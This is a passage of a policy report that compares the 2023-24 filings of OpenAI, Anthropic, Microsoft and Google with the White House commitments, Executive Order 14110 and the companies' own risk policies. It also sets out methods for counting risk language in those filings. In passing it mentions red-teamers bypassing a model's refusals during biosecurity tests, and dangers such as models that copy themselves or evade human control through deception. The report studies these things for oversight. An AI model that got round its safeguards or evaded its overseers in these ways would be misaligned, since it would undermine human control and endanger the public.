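
The eight commitments do not specify what a company must do if a test goes badly. They set no threshold for dangerous results, and none requires a company to delay a release. The introduction refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. But a company could find that its model gave useful help with a nerve agent, describe the result in general terms and release the model without clearly breaking any numbered commitment. Anthropic had told NTIA that such a result should halt deployment unless the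 safeguards were sufficient.

The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To meet it, companies had to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new threats, so a company that joined but withheld an alarming result would arguably have complied. The commitment is much weaker than the registration of training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed with NTIA. The commitments also don't address antitrust law, on which Anthropic had asked for guidance.

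The third commitment, on protecting model weights, is more concrete. Companies agreed to limit access to employees who need it for their jobs, set up a robust programme to detect insider threats, and store and work with weights in a secure environment. Protecting weights was also in each company's commercial interest, and the text describes them as "core intellectual property". The commitment applies only to unreleased weights, so Meta, which had been promoting open models, could sign and continue to publish its weights.

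The introduction says companies have a duty to test for biological and cybersecurity risks and publish the results. But the sixth commitment, on public reports, requires them to include dangerous-capability evaluations only as far as disclosure is responsible. There are good reasons for that limit, since a detailed report could help an attacker, but each company decides for itself what is responsible.

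### Which models the commitments covered

The commitments that mention particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. These commitments therefore did not cover anything the companies were already selling, and neither did OpenAI's licensing proposal. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien considered it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models.

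The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments would cover more models as the industry advanced. If it refers to the time of each release, a company in second place might never have to test anything, however capable its models became. The first reading is more natural because the text lists specific models, but the second is still possible. The word "overall" is also a problem, because a model trained mainly on biological data might be worse than GPT-4 at almost everything, and so fall outside the commitments, but still be more useful to someone making a pathogen.

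The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the text, the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but "must lead towards future binding regulations". Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

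OpenAI welcomed the commitments in *Moving AI governance forward*, which reproduced them in full. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws for highly capable systems. OpenAI also promised to keep investing in ways to assess dangerous capabilities. The document didn't mention licensing, which OpenAI had supported in its NTIA filing less than six weeks earlier.

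### Did the companies name severe risks more plainly?

For OpenAI, the difference from June is large. For Anthropic it is mixed.

| Subject | White House commitments | OpenAI's NTIA filing | Anthropic's NTIA filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Not named | Weapons design, kind not specified |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Not named | Offensive cyberattacks |
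| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Not named | Models that copy themselves and acquire resources |
| Deception and persuasion | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Security of models | Access limits, insider-threat detection, secure storage | A possible duty of licensees | Auditors should work through an API to reduce the risk of theft |
| Result of a failed test | Not stated | Not stated | Deployment halts if safeguards are insufficient |

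Google's position probably changed at least as much as OpenAI's. Press coverage of Google's June filing does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but in July the company signed a text that listed weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, which is one way people could lose control of a model.

The White House commitments are more specific about weapons than Anthropic had been, but they omit its concern about deception and manipulation. They also don't mention alignment, which OpenAI had raised in June. They require tests for self-replication but don't explain why a model that copies itself would be dangerous.

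The commitments also do not describe the scale of the harm. The words "catastrophic", "existential" and "extreme" do not appear, and the strongest general phrase is "significant national security threats". Readers have to infer from their own knowledge of biological weapons that the text is about mass casualties.

The commitments show that by late July, all four companies were willing to put their names to specific dangers that could kill many people. They do not show that the companies had been hiding these dangers in June and admitted them under pressure from the White House. A testing programme has to specify what to test for, whereas a reply to NTIA's questions about audits did not have to name particular dangers. The administration also helped to produce the text, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell which side asked for "self-replicate". The companies may have had a competitive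 reason to sign together. A company that warns alone about its own products helping to make weapons could frighten customers, but seven companies that sign the same warning share that risk.

### Microsoft's pledge to support licensing

Microsoft (2023) made 14 further pledges in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, dated 19 July. The eighth was to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. Microsoft could keep this promise by advocating for such a regime, even if Congress never passed a law.

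Microsoft gave much more detail about this pledge than journalists reported from its NTIA filing. It supported a new regulator, as it had in its May blueprint. The regulator would first set a threshold that excluded existing models and covered only the few that were very advanced or redefined the frontier. Microsoft accepted either computing power or capability as the basis but expected a capability threshold to last longer. Altman had expressed a similar preference in the Senate.

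As in the blueprint, developers of models above the threshold would have to give advance notice, assess risks and arrange expert testing. The tests would take place at several checkpoints. Deployment controls would depend on the remaining risk. Monitoring after release would check that the model stayed under human control.

Microsoft did not make clear whether developers would need permission to train a model or would only have to notify the regulator first. Advance notification implies that a developer can start training once it has told the regulator, but elsewhere in the paper Microsoft refers to licences for "model development and deployment", which suggests that training would need permission as well. OpenAI's filing was similarly unclear.

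Microsoft was clearer about data centres, whose operators would need their own licence. To get one, they would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and possibly show that they complied with export controls. Besides checking customers and providing a back-up safety brake, they might have to exchange threat intelligence with developers and the regulator, and report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run.

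Such reports could reveal a run that a developer had not disclosed, but only where operators held licences. Microsoft said that moving model weights across borders was "currently trivial" and gave this as a reason for international cooperation. Without cooperation, a developer or thief could take a finished model to a country with no such rules.

Microsoft also clarified that the public registry of high-risk systems it had recommended to NTIA would explain in non-technical language how organisations use those systems. It cited Amsterdam's register of municipal algorithms as an example. Such a registry would therefore contain little information about the dangerous capabilities of the underlying models.

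Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, and to have outside experts test such models for dangerous capabilities before release. But the most capable models it was selling came from OpenAI, and for those it promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results. So Microsoft would have to do the most demanding testing only if it began to build such models itself.

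It also reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would work with the White House on a forum to recommend standards for "mitigating potential large-scale risks". Third parties would have to be able to check compliance independently, and the four companies would update the White House on their progress at the end of 2023. The phrase "large-scale" comes closer to describing the size of the harm than any wording in the shared commitments.

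### Microsoft's paper for the UK summit

Microsoft repeated its support for licensing that autumn in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written for the UK AI Safety Summit after the British government asked companies about nine areas of safety practice. It now wanted governments to coordinate the licensing of highly capable frontier models globally. The passage mentions licensees and "their regulators" but not a new American agency or licences for data centres. This doesn't mean Microsoft had dropped either idea, since it was writing for another government and cited its July paper and its May post on governing AI.

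The paper was more specific about testing than Microsoft's July pledge, which had referred only to "dangerous capabilities". Microsoft said outside experts would look for dangers "related to biosecurity and cybersecurity" in any highly capable models it trained. It was still building the capacity for these tests, it said.

Microsoft also disclosed that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. A joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021, conducted the reviews and had already examined several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not say in that passage what the thresholds were or what result would stop a release. A licensing authority would have had to decide both, and Microsoft's experience with the board could have been a useful starting point.

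## The NIST request under Executive Order 14110

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 left companies to decide how much to tell the government about dangerous models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, made some of that reporting compulsory. It also required NIST to write guidelines for testing models, and in December NIST asked the public for advice.

This report counts the replies as part of the 2023 consultations because NIST made the request that year, although they were not due until 2 February 2024. OpenAI, for example, was still writing its reply in 2024, since it refers to an announcement the company had made on 15 January.

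### Which models the order covered

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with a list of possible harms that puts fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs before "risks to national security". The provisions on severe risk are mostly in section 4 and depend on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", where "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military applications.

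Under the official text in the Federal Register (2023), such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of the danger:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
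- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many different targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The White House commitments had covered self-replication but not nuclear weapons or deception. The order's definition also applies regardless of safeguards, so it includes a model that refuses every question about nerve agents but could give useful answers if someone removed the refusals.

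### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands on industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any dual-use foundation model they were developing or intended to develop. Companies had to describe current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, the results of red-team tests, and any steps taken in response to those results.

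The tests were to follow NIST's guidelines. Until those existed, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order used computing power to decide who had to report until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions.

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold |
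|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| Having a computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with fast links between the machines |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller size. However, this threshold fits poorly with the definition, because a model that predicts protein structures is not useful in a wide range of contexts and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

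The cluster threshold was so high that a cluster meeting it and running at full theoretical speed would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or less than 12 days. Building one would take about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A company with 25,000 of them, about 8% of the reportable capacity, could reach the model threshold in a few months. The developer would have to report that training run, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster, so officials could not have relied on cluster reports to find a run that a developer had hidden.

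Anthropic had suggested the same figure, 10<sup>26</sup>, to NTIA in June as a threshold for registering training runs. The order does not explain where its number came from, and no known source traces it to Anthropic or any other company. Another provision would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models with potential for malicious hacking. It resembles the know-your-customer checks that Microsoft wanted, but this does not show who had the idea first.

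The order created a form of pre-registration rather than licensing, and section 4.2 did not require anyone to stop if a test went badly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### NIST's tasks and the replies it received

NIST had no role in approving models. NIST (2024) later presented a schedule with a deadline of 26 July 2024 for the red-teaming guidelines, the start of work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and a plan for promoting international standards. A report on identifying synthetic content was due a month earlier.

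The red-teaming guidelines mattered most to the companies, because they would have to send the government the results of tests based on the guidelines. A developer that answered NIST's questions could therefore help shape the tests it would have to report on.

NIST asked when red teaming is most useful, what it can't find, who should be on a team, what it costs small organisations, and whether to test the model alone or the whole product. It also asked about ways to label AI-generated material and trace its origin, and about how countries could develop standards together. NIST was handling some related tasks separately, including its work on synthetic nucleic acids, the made-to-order DNA and RNA that someone might need to build a virus (NIST, 2023). A company that wrote only about AI models was therefore not necessarily neglecting the rest of biosecurity.

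NIST's list of the comments it received has 242 entries, including one from each of the four companies, all dated 2 February 2024. OpenAI's and Microsoft's replies are online. A search did not find the text of Anthropic's or Google's reply, so this section does not cover what those two companies proposed or whether they cited their own policies.

### The first versions of two company policies

Between NTIA's consultation and NIST's, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the original version to 19 September 2023. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, three days before NIST's request appeared in the Federal Register.

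| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, beta version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of catastrophic risk | Large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm for many people |
| Scale | AI Safety Levels (ASL) for the whole model, from ASL-1 upwards | Low, medium, high or critical, scored separately for each area of risk |
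| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and autonomy | Cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy |
| Testing during training | After each fourfold rise in effective computing power | After each twofold rise |
| Limit on release | At ASL-3, no release if expert red teamers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | No release if any area is above medium after safeguards |
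| Limit on development | Pause if the precautions for the next level aren't ready | Stop if any area is still critical after safeguards |

Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that scored high for biological weapons could go on sale only if safeguards brought the score down to medium. The company could keep developing it in the meantime.

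These policies filled a gap in the White House commitments, which did not specify what a company must do after a bad result. Anthropic had told NTIA that models above a risk threshold should not go on sale without sufficient safeguards, and its policy made this a company rule. But each company wrote its own thresholds, ran or commissioned its own tests and could change its policy later. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's original policy with government guidance on the subject. One weakness was that the policy included little about alerting governments to danger. Biden's order partly addressed this by requiring companies to report their red-team results.

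Anthropic was testing for biological risks before it wrote the policy. In July 2023 it published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts learned to get around the model's refusals and used a special interface without the monitoring that protected the public version. They found that leading models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful expert-level knowledge.

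This work must have been under way when Anthropic wrote to NTIA in June, yet that filing does not mention biological weapons. Anthropic clearly knew about the danger and was spending money to study it, so it chose to leave the subject out of a reply about audits.

### How OpenAI tested for biological risk

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) began with its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a way to deal with "catastrophically dangerous risks". OpenAI had avoided such explicit terms in its earlier NTIA filing and had not named any dangerous capabilities. It now listed the framework's four areas and promised to watch for "unknown unknown" risks. In a later comment to NTIA about open model weights, OpenAI wrote of catastrophic risks that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent".

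Most of the detail in the reply to NIST is about one study of whether GPT-4 gives people more help creating biological threats than they could get without it. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the participants, who were biology experts and students, to a control group that could use the internet, databases, articles and their own knowledge but no AI. The other half could also use GPT-4. Outside biosecurity specialists helped design the tasks and grade the answers.

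The quantity of interest is the uplift:

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

In a hypothetical example, the control group averages 5.0 out of 10 and the GPT-4 group averages 5.4, an uplift of 0.4. Researchers must then work out whether chance could explain a difference that small and, if the difference is real, whether it would help anyone carry out an attack.

OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would significantly increase the danger, and that new technology might make it easier to turn online information into a physical weapon. A larger study could measure the uplift more precisely, but regulators would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

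OpenAI recommended the same approach for other dangers, arguing that developers should measure how much a model adds to existing resources. This is sensible, because a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little risk. But the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI's control group could not use AI. If a company instead compared each new model with its previous one, each increase in risk could look harmless even as the total became large. OpenAI did not propose this, but its call for an "appropriate baseline" does not rule it out.

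OpenAI thought evaluations should involve people who know the subject and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. It trained the participants in its study to use GPT-4 effectively. It also wanted more outside organisations to run evaluations, but did not ask NIST to require outside tests. Anthropic had found in its collaboration with the Alignment Research Center that auditors depended heavily on company staff, and OpenAI's recommendation to design evaluations "in close cooperation with AI experts" could create the same dependence.

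OpenAI gave much less information about the other areas in its framework. It mentioned cybersecurity as a risk that exists even without AI, and persuasion as an ability that might call for red teaming, but described no results for either. It named model autonomy without giving an example of a test for it, although ARC had tested GPT-4 for self-replication almost a year earlier.

### OpenAI's red teaming

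OpenAI wanted red teamers to test a model before the company added safeguards, to learn what it could do without them. Later rounds would look for weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI also sometimes tested new products built on existing models. For example, when it let users make customised versions of ChatGPT, the underlying model was the same but people could use it in new ways.

OpenAI recruited outside experts through a network whose selection criteria included expertise, geographical diversity and a lack of conflicts of interest, but it still selected the experts itself.

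OpenAI acknowledged that red teaming can reveal that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often this will happen or how much harm it would cause. It therefore used red-team findings as starting points for more systematic tests. If an expert finds one question that gets a model to give instructions for a dangerous experiment, researchers can write many variations, have specialists label the answers and use the collection to test later models. Red-team results also go out of date quickly, because models change after release and other companies build products on them with different safeguards.

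OpenAI told NIST that studies with human participants were expensive, mainly because of security and the number of people and hours involved, and asked it to take this into account. That request could have limited how demanding NIST's standards became. OpenAI gave no cost figures for its own study.

### Microsoft's doubts about measurement

Microsoft (2024) was more sceptical about evaluation, telling NIST that there were no widely recognised scientific methods for proving that an AI test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark's answers may have been in a model's training data, or the model's score may change with the wording of a question. Microsoft called the evaluation of emergent abilities, which appear unexpectedly as models grow, "currently anecdotal".

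If Microsoft was right, neither company policies nor government rules could depend heavily on test scores. Microsoft advised users to adjust their trust in the results accordingly and warned against relying on idealised thresholds. Its example was a system that transcribes medical conversations, which might be worth using if it makes fewer mistakes than people do, even if it is not perfectly accurate. That argument works for transcription errors but is much less helpful for a model that might help someone make a weapon, where there is no existing human service to improve on.

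Microsoft asked NIST to define what makes a test valid, publish guidance on common mistakes, coordinate with safety institutes in other countries and keep a catalogue of tests that federal agencies could trust. These recommendations would help with any kind of AI risk.

Microsoft reported limited progress in measuring CBRN weapons risks, so companies relied more on red teaming. But few people understand such weapons, much of what they know is secret, and hardly any of them also know how to attack AI models. Microsoft proposed a partnership between companies and government that would not need "unicorns", people with every necessary skill and security clearance. Lead agencies would bring the specialists together so that companies didn't have to approach each agency separately. As Microsoft acknowledged, NIST could encourage other agencies to take part but could not order them to. The proposal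 would fit Google's hub-and-spoke model, except that Google had publicly emphasized regulators of ordinary industries.

Microsoft also raised a legal obstacle that OpenAI did not mention. A tester who asks a model to produce malware or information about bioweapons might break the law if the model complies. Microsoft wanted policymakers to consider safe harbours, which protect people from legal penalties for specified conduct. A safe harbour would remove a good reason not to test, although a badly drafted one could protect careless testers.

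Microsoft said red teaming was neither "a panacea" nor "a universal requirement", and recommended using risk-based criteria to decide which systems needed it. It required its own high-risk systems to be red teamed internally by people independent of the developers, usually a team that reported to a different executive. This gives the testers some freedom from the product team, but they still work for the company that wants to sell the product. Microsoft said outside review might or might not include red teaming.

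It put the cost of a typical red-teaming exercise led by outside experts at $25,000 to $75,000 in early 2024. That is a serious expense for a small business with a simple product but a trivial one for a company training a frontier model. Cost is therefore a good argument against universal red teaming but a poor one against testing the few models that the order's reporting rules covered.

The sections on evaluation and red teaming do not discuss models that copy themselves or escape human control. Their examples of cyber risk are mostly attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model or its data, rather than attacks a model might carry out. They rely on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and NIST's risk management framework, which apply to AI products generally.

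### Labels for synthetic content

OpenAI and Microsoft supported C2PA, a standard that attaches signed information about a file's origin. It lets a news publisher show that a photograph is its own, but does little to stop a determined forger, who can remove the information. OpenAI admitted that the information could be removed from its own images and added that social media sites usually removed it. Microsoft, a co-founder of the group behind the standard, recommended combining it with watermarks, which may survive a screenshot. Fake images can damage an election, but these passages have little bearing on mass-casualty risks.

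### Why the replies hardly mention licensing

OpenAI does not mention licensing or registration in its reply, and Microsoft does not ask for licences in its sections on evaluation and red teaming. Microsoft had supported licensing a few months earlier in its paper for the UK summit, so the company probably had not changed its mind.

The main reason is that NIST could not act on such a proposal. It writes voluntary standards, and the order had told it to produce specific guidelines. Congress would have to create a licensing system. NIST had announced that it would use the replies to draft guidance, so it wanted technical information. Microsoft followed the request so closely that many of its headings repeat NIST's topics and cite the relevant part of the notice. By May, NIST (2024) was collecting comments on drafts about secure software development for dual-use models and about synthetic content.

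The choice of agency does not explain everything that companies left out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, recommended in its *FLI Response to NIST Request for Information* (2024) that NIST consider minimum criteria for unacceptable risks. NIST could have included such criteria in voluntary guidance even without the power to license models.

OpenAI was well placed to make a similar recommendation, because its Preparedness Framework already contained rules for when to withhold a model or stop developing it. The company told NIST about the framework's risk areas but not about these rules. Its uncertainty about how to interpret the biology study may explain why it did not want NIST to adopt a fixed threshold, but it had set thresholds for itself only six weeks earlier.

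## Comparing the filings and measuring their risk language

The four companies could each have replied to all three agencies, for a total of twelve replies. Public records or press reports confirm nine. The table gives the dates of those nine and the page counts of the ones sent to NTIA. OSTP and NIST set page limits, so the length of a reply to either is a weaker sign of how much the company had to say.

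| | NTIA | OSTP | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 June 2023, 6 pages | No reply found | 2 February 2024, text online |
| Microsoft | June 2023, 16 pages | No reply found | 2 February 2024, text online |
| Anthropic | June 2023, 21 pages | No reply found | 2 February 2024, on NIST's list but text not found |
| Google | June 2023, 33 pages | Reply covered by the press, date and length not reported | 2 February 2024, on NIST's list but text not found |

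"No reply found" does not mean that the company didn't file. The page counts for OpenAI, Microsoft and Google come from Torres.

The second table compares what the companies told NTIA, the only agency to which all four replied without a page limit. The Microsoft and Google entries come from press coverage, mainly by Torres and Search Engine Journal. "Not reported" means no journalist mentioned the subject, although the company may have.

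| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Supports developing it for future models | Not proposed, but a risk threshold could halt a release | Supports it for foundation models and data centres | No support reported |
| Registration of training runs | "Could be appropriate to consider" | Yes, from about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Not reported, though its May blueprint included advance notice | Not reported |
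| Outside testing | "May be increasingly valuable" | Mandatory before release, once good services exist | Red teaming, not reported whether by outsiders | Independent risk assessments for deployers of high-risk systems |
| New regulator | Not proposed, though Altman had asked the Senate for one | Not proposed | Not reported, though its May blueprint proposed one | Opposed |
| Named severe harms | None | Weapons design, cyberattacks, self-copying, deception | None reported | None reported |

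OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licences but are not known to have named any severe harms to NTIA, while Anthropic named several without asking for licences. This is enough to show that counting frightening words is a poor way to judge how much regulation a company wanted, but two full texts and two sets of summaries are too few to establish a general pattern.

### How to measure risk language

Counting words is quick and easy to repeat. Reading catches the dangers that a keyword search misses, but two readers may disagree. A sound measurement uses both:

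1. Choose the documents, and fix the list before counting anything. A filing, a blog post and a research paper from the same company have different purposes.
2. Clean the text. Remove page numbers, printed links and any questions copied from the agency, and repair words that the computer has run together.
3. Count the explicit terms. Decide in advance whether related words like "extremely" count.
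4. Code the passages by theme. A coder reads each paragraph and marks those about, say, dangerous capabilities, whether or not they contain an explicit term.
5. Divide by length, so that a long filing doesn't look more worried merely because it is long.
6. Ask a second coder to mark the same text without seeing the first coder's marks, and compare the results.

Step 5 gives two different quantities:

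rate of a term = 1,000 × number of occurrences ÷ number of words

share of a theme = words in the marked passages ÷ words in the whole filing

### A count of two filings

The NTIA filings by OpenAI and Anthropic make a good test because both companies proposed strong controls on dangerous models. Without headings and footnotes, OpenAI's filing has about 2,220 words. Anthropic's has roughly 7,000, not counting the questions it copied from NTIA. The table shows how often some search terms occur, including in headings.

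| Search | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic", "existential" or "extreme" as whole words | 0 | 1 |
| The same three terms and related words | 0 | 2 |
| "Dangerous" | 5 | 8 |
| "Licensing" as a whole word | 3 | 1 |
| Any word beginning "licens-" | 8 | 1 |

Anthropic uses only one explicit term, "existential", when describing the Alignment Research Center's work. The related word, "extremely", comes from a complaint that evaluating AI systems is "extremely difficult" and does not refer to the scale of harm. The rate of explicit terms is zero for OpenAI and about 0.14 per 1,000 words for Anthropic. A researcher relying only on these counts would conclude that neither company was concerned about catastrophe.

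Coding by theme gives very different results. OpenAI's filing is fairly easy to code this way because the company discusses dangerous capabilities and licensing under separate headings.

| Part of OpenAI's filing | Words (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 670 | 30% |
| Current practices | 880 | 40% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 160 | 7% |
| Independent assessments | 240 | 11% |
| Registration and licensing | 240 | 11% |
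| Linking text | 30 | 1% |

The share for dangerous capabilities and licensing together is

(160 + 240) ÷ 2,220 ≈ 18%,

or slightly more than a sixth. OpenAI gave more than twice as much space to its existing practices, but 18% is a lot for subjects that NTIA's questions hardly touched.

The result depends heavily on the coding rule. If the coder marks only sentences that contain the word "dangerous", the share falls from 18% to 4%. Adding the paragraph in which OpenAI called its use of computing power a "promising basis" for extra duties to the original count raises the share to 21%. Adding the section on independent assessments instead raises it to 29%. Each rule is defensible, so a published percentage means little unless the researcher also publishes the rule.

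Anthropic's proposals are harder to code because they are spread across several answers. Passages on dangerous-capability tests, the risk threshold, registration and related controls take up about a sixth of its text, or about a fifth if the coder includes those on its work with the Alignment Research Center and on using computing power to trigger audits. The two companies therefore gave these subjects a similar share of their filings, but Anthropic wrote about three times as much on them and named specific dangers.

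A second coder would probably disagree about some of these passages. OpenAI's filing has 30 paragraphs, six of them in the sections on dangerous capabilities and licensing. If one coder marked only those six and another also marked the four on independent assessments, they would agree on 26 of the 30, or 87%.

That sounds good, but a careless coder who marked nothing at all would agree with the first coder on 24 paragraphs, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

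kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance that both coders mark a given paragraph at random is 6/30 × 10/30, and the chance that neither does is 24/30 × 20/30. Together these give a 0.60 chance of agreement. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or about 0.67, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1 and the coder who marked nothing would get zero.

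### Where the count can go wrong

Extracting text from PDF files causes some of the worst errors. In Anthropic's filing, extraction removes many of the spaces, so "design weapons" becomes "designweapons", and a search for "weapons" as a separate word misses the filing's only mention of weapons. In a plain-text copy of the pledges by Microsoft (2023), an unreadable symbol replaces the letters "ti" in words such as "continue", so a search would have missed "existential" if Microsoft had written it there.

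Even when the text is extracted correctly, a word count can include irrelevant uses and miss relevant ones. An automatic count of "licensing" would include Anthropic's remark about the ownership of AI-generated works. In OpenAI's filing, the same search would miss "license", "licensees" and "licensure", which account for five of the eight relevant words.

Links and footnotes can add words that are not part of a company's argument. Anthropic's PDF prints its web links at the foot of the page, and two links to an article about the company's views contain the word "safety". It also links twice to a Google DeepMind post about the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, but the word "extreme" does not appear in Anthropic's own text. OpenAI's filing has six footnotes, so a researcher has to treat links and footnotes the same way in both documents.

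Dividing word counts by length keeps long filings from scoring higher just because they are long, but it can overstate the concern in short ones. Anthropic used "dangerous" eight times and OpenAI five, but OpenAI's rate was about twice as high because its filing was so much shorter. OpenAI therefore looks more worried by this measure, although it named no dangerous capability and Anthropic named several. Anthropic's filing is also longer because it gave its recommendations in a summary and again after its answers. It set out the risk threshold twice and asked for more funding for evaluation research three times, in nearly the same words.

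The agency's questions affect the results in two ways. Anthropic reprinted eleven of them, about 375 words that include "accountability" 16 times. These are easy to delete, but the questions also influenced what companies chose to write, which is much harder to correct for. OpenAI used explicit language about catastrophe with NIST but not with NTIA. It may have become more worried in the eight months between the filings, and it may also have been responding to different questions, since NIST asked about weapons while NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) focused on assurance. Counting words can't separate these explanations.

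The last problem is missing filings. If a researcher enters zero instead of "missing" for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at OSTP, the industry's interest in severe risk will appear to drop in July 2023 and recover in February 2024. Press summaries also shouldn't be counted with full filings, because a journalist has already chosen which words to keep.

### Published studies of company filings

A search found no published study that counts the risk language in these companies' 2023 filings and compares it with that in their 2025 filings. Several studies provide parts of such a comparison.

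*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, is the closest thing to a 2023 baseline. It is a table of policy positions compiled after the White House commitments of July 2023. It covers OpenAI, Google (including DeepMind) and Anthropic, and draws on their NTIA filings as well as blog posts, testimony and research papers. Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine person-hours on it and left a cell blank if they found no evidence either way. Of the three companies, they listed only OpenAI and Anthropic as supporting "licensing and/or registration".

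That category treats two very different rules as one. The totals also combine firm support with possible support, which the table distinguishes only by colour. For example, Wei and colleagues counted all three companies under independent review before training, although the entry for Google describes internal reviews and the one for Anthropic describes registration. They also used a research paper by Shevlane and colleagues as evidence of Google's position, even though its authors came from many institutions. The table has no column for Microsoft. It helps readers find where each company discussed a proposal, but it can't measure how much attention any of them gave to catastrophic risk.

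Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper, combines lobbying records with 36 comments by AI companies on various federal requests, including Microsoft's NTIA filing. In 2024, the eight companies studied disclosed lobbying on a combined 401 bills and resolutions, 84 of them about AI. Microsoft accounted for 30 of those 84, Google for 22, OpenAI for nine and Anthropic for four. The 401 and 84 are sums across companies, so a bill that two of them lobbied on may be counted twice. Dinesh identified AI bills by words in their titles, which would miss AI provisions in bills with general titles.

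Dinesh's main case study compares companies' 2025 comments with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He inferred from their similarities that the companies had influenced the plan, and argued that the similarities were no coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies to rulemaking, and the administration was asking for ideas for a plan. Officials and companies might also have reached the same view independently. Dinesh did not count risk terms or publish a coding rule, so his study offers no baseline for risk language.

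*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) is a much larger study, but it covers only 2025. It examines 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. The researchers read 45 closely, including those from all four companies, and used a language model to classify the whole set. The model assigned each comment two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". It also discarded 485 comments as lacking meaningful policy input. Carvão and colleagues concluded that advocacy for safety was largely absent from the industry's comments, with Anthropic a notable exception.

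To check the method, Carvão and colleagues first compared the answers of two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on the type of institution in about 99% of cases and on its worldview in about 85%. These are raw percentages, so some of the agreement could be due to chance. Two models can also make the same mistake, so a human check is valuable. The 85% predates the final instructions, which added new examples and rules for ambiguous cases.

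The labels are a bigger problem for anyone interested in catastrophic risk. The model had instructions to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American AI leadership in international competition. The instructions also listed "containment" as a typical phrase for both hawks and safety advocates. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Anthropic's 2025 submission presented AI risks in the language of national security. A passage about a model that could help make weapons might therefore get either label, depending on how the company framed it. Each comment gets only two labels, so a short but serious warning in a long filing about energy and trade could be reflected in neither.

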